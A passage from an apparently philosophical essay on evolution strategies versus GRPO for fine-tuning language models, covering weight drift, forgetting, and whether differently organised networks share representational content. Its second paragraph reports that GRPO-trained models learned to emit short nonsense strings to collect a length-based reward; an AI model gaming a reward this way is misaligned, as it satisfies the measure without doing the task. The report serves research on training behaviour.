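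One task was to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The evolutionary method raised the score of a model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%, while GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, raised it to 32.5%. The evolutionary method did better than GRPO on all seven models tested.

In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues gave both methods the same feedback, rewarding a model only for answers of about the right length. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to output short strings of nonsense symbols unless the researchers added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with the evolutionary method never did this, even with no penalty. Qiu and colleagues say the main reason is that the evolutionary method favours weights that still score well when changed slightly, so a trick that works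 only for very specific weights would fail in most of the noisy copies. They add that the mechanisms behind such differences need more study. The experiment used just two questions for tuning and eight for testing, so the result may not generalise.

The weights changed in a surprising way. On the number task, the changes were almost indistinguishable from a random walk, even though accuracy had risen greatly. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) helps to explain this by working out what the method does when the reward doesn't depend on the weights at all. After *T* steps, the expected squared distance that a model with *d* weights has moved is

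$$\mathbb{E}\,|\theta_T - \theta_0|^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\, T\, d}{N}$$

With Qiu and colleagues' settings (*α* = 0.0005, *N* = 30 and 500 steps), each weight would typically drift by about 0.002 even without any selection. Across 3 billion weights, that adds up to a distance of about 112. In a real task, some directions affect the reward, but the model can still drift in the directions that don't. This is compatible with the proofs that mutation and selection follow the gradient on average, because a single run with only 30 copies per step can be very far from the average.

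*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared an evolved model with one tuned by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. After 500 steps, the evolved model's weights had moved about a thousand times as far. GRPO left about 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while the evolutionary method changed far more of them. The paper attributes the loss of earlier abilities to these large, widespread changes. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead finds that a small share of the larger changes produces most of the improvement, that the rest do little, and that models largely keep their other abilities under suitable settings. It attributes the earlier forgetting to training too closely on a narrow set of examples. This explanation seems more plausible, because weights can drift far without affecting the reward, though settings clearly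 matter.

Because of drift, most of the changes in an evolved model are there by chance, even though they went through the same selection process as the useful ones. So a state doesn't have a function just because an evolutionary process or gradient descent produced it. One still has to show that the state's effects explain why it is there.

### What different insides imply about content

Two networks can be organised differently while their states have the same content. For example, Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved skull network by rearranging its neurons into layers and adding new ones that only pass a value along, which left the calculation unchanged. Two modular addition networks that use different frequencies also differ only in their vehicles. A large distance between two networks' internal representations therefore may not mean that their content differs. *Decoupling Search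 and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) reported a cosine distance close to 1 between representations found by a search procedure and those learned by gradient descent, meaning they were nearly perpendicular. But renumbering a network's neurons can also produce a large cosine distance without changing what the network does.

In other cases, the intermediate steps differ. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that some gradient-trained networks do modular addition by a different method from the one above. They named the two methods "clock", which adds two angles, and "pizza", which uses the midpoint between two points on the circle. Both lead to a state that tracks the sum, but only the pizza method has a state for the midpoint. A single network can also use several methods in parallel. Since gradient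 descent produced both methods, a difference of this size between an evolved network and a trained one wouldn't show that only one of them has content.

How a network is organised matters more when a claim about its content requires a single state. If a network draws the two sides of a skull by separate calculations, it may have one state about the left eye and another about the right, but it probably has none about eyes in general. It would still have content, but that content would be narrower. Similarly, Othello-GPT's local rules can still produce a state that is right or wrong about who owns a square.

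Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured in this way. They report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They conclude that it used different mechanisms for the two sums, but a single adding mechanism could also have failed because it received a worse signal about the animals. GPT-4 got such sums right, which could mean either that training had unified the mechanisms or that each had become good enough. Swapping activations between the two kinds of sum would help to decide whether they share a mechanism. If a state for "four" taken from the erasers worked equally well for the geese, we would have good reason to say that the state was about the number.
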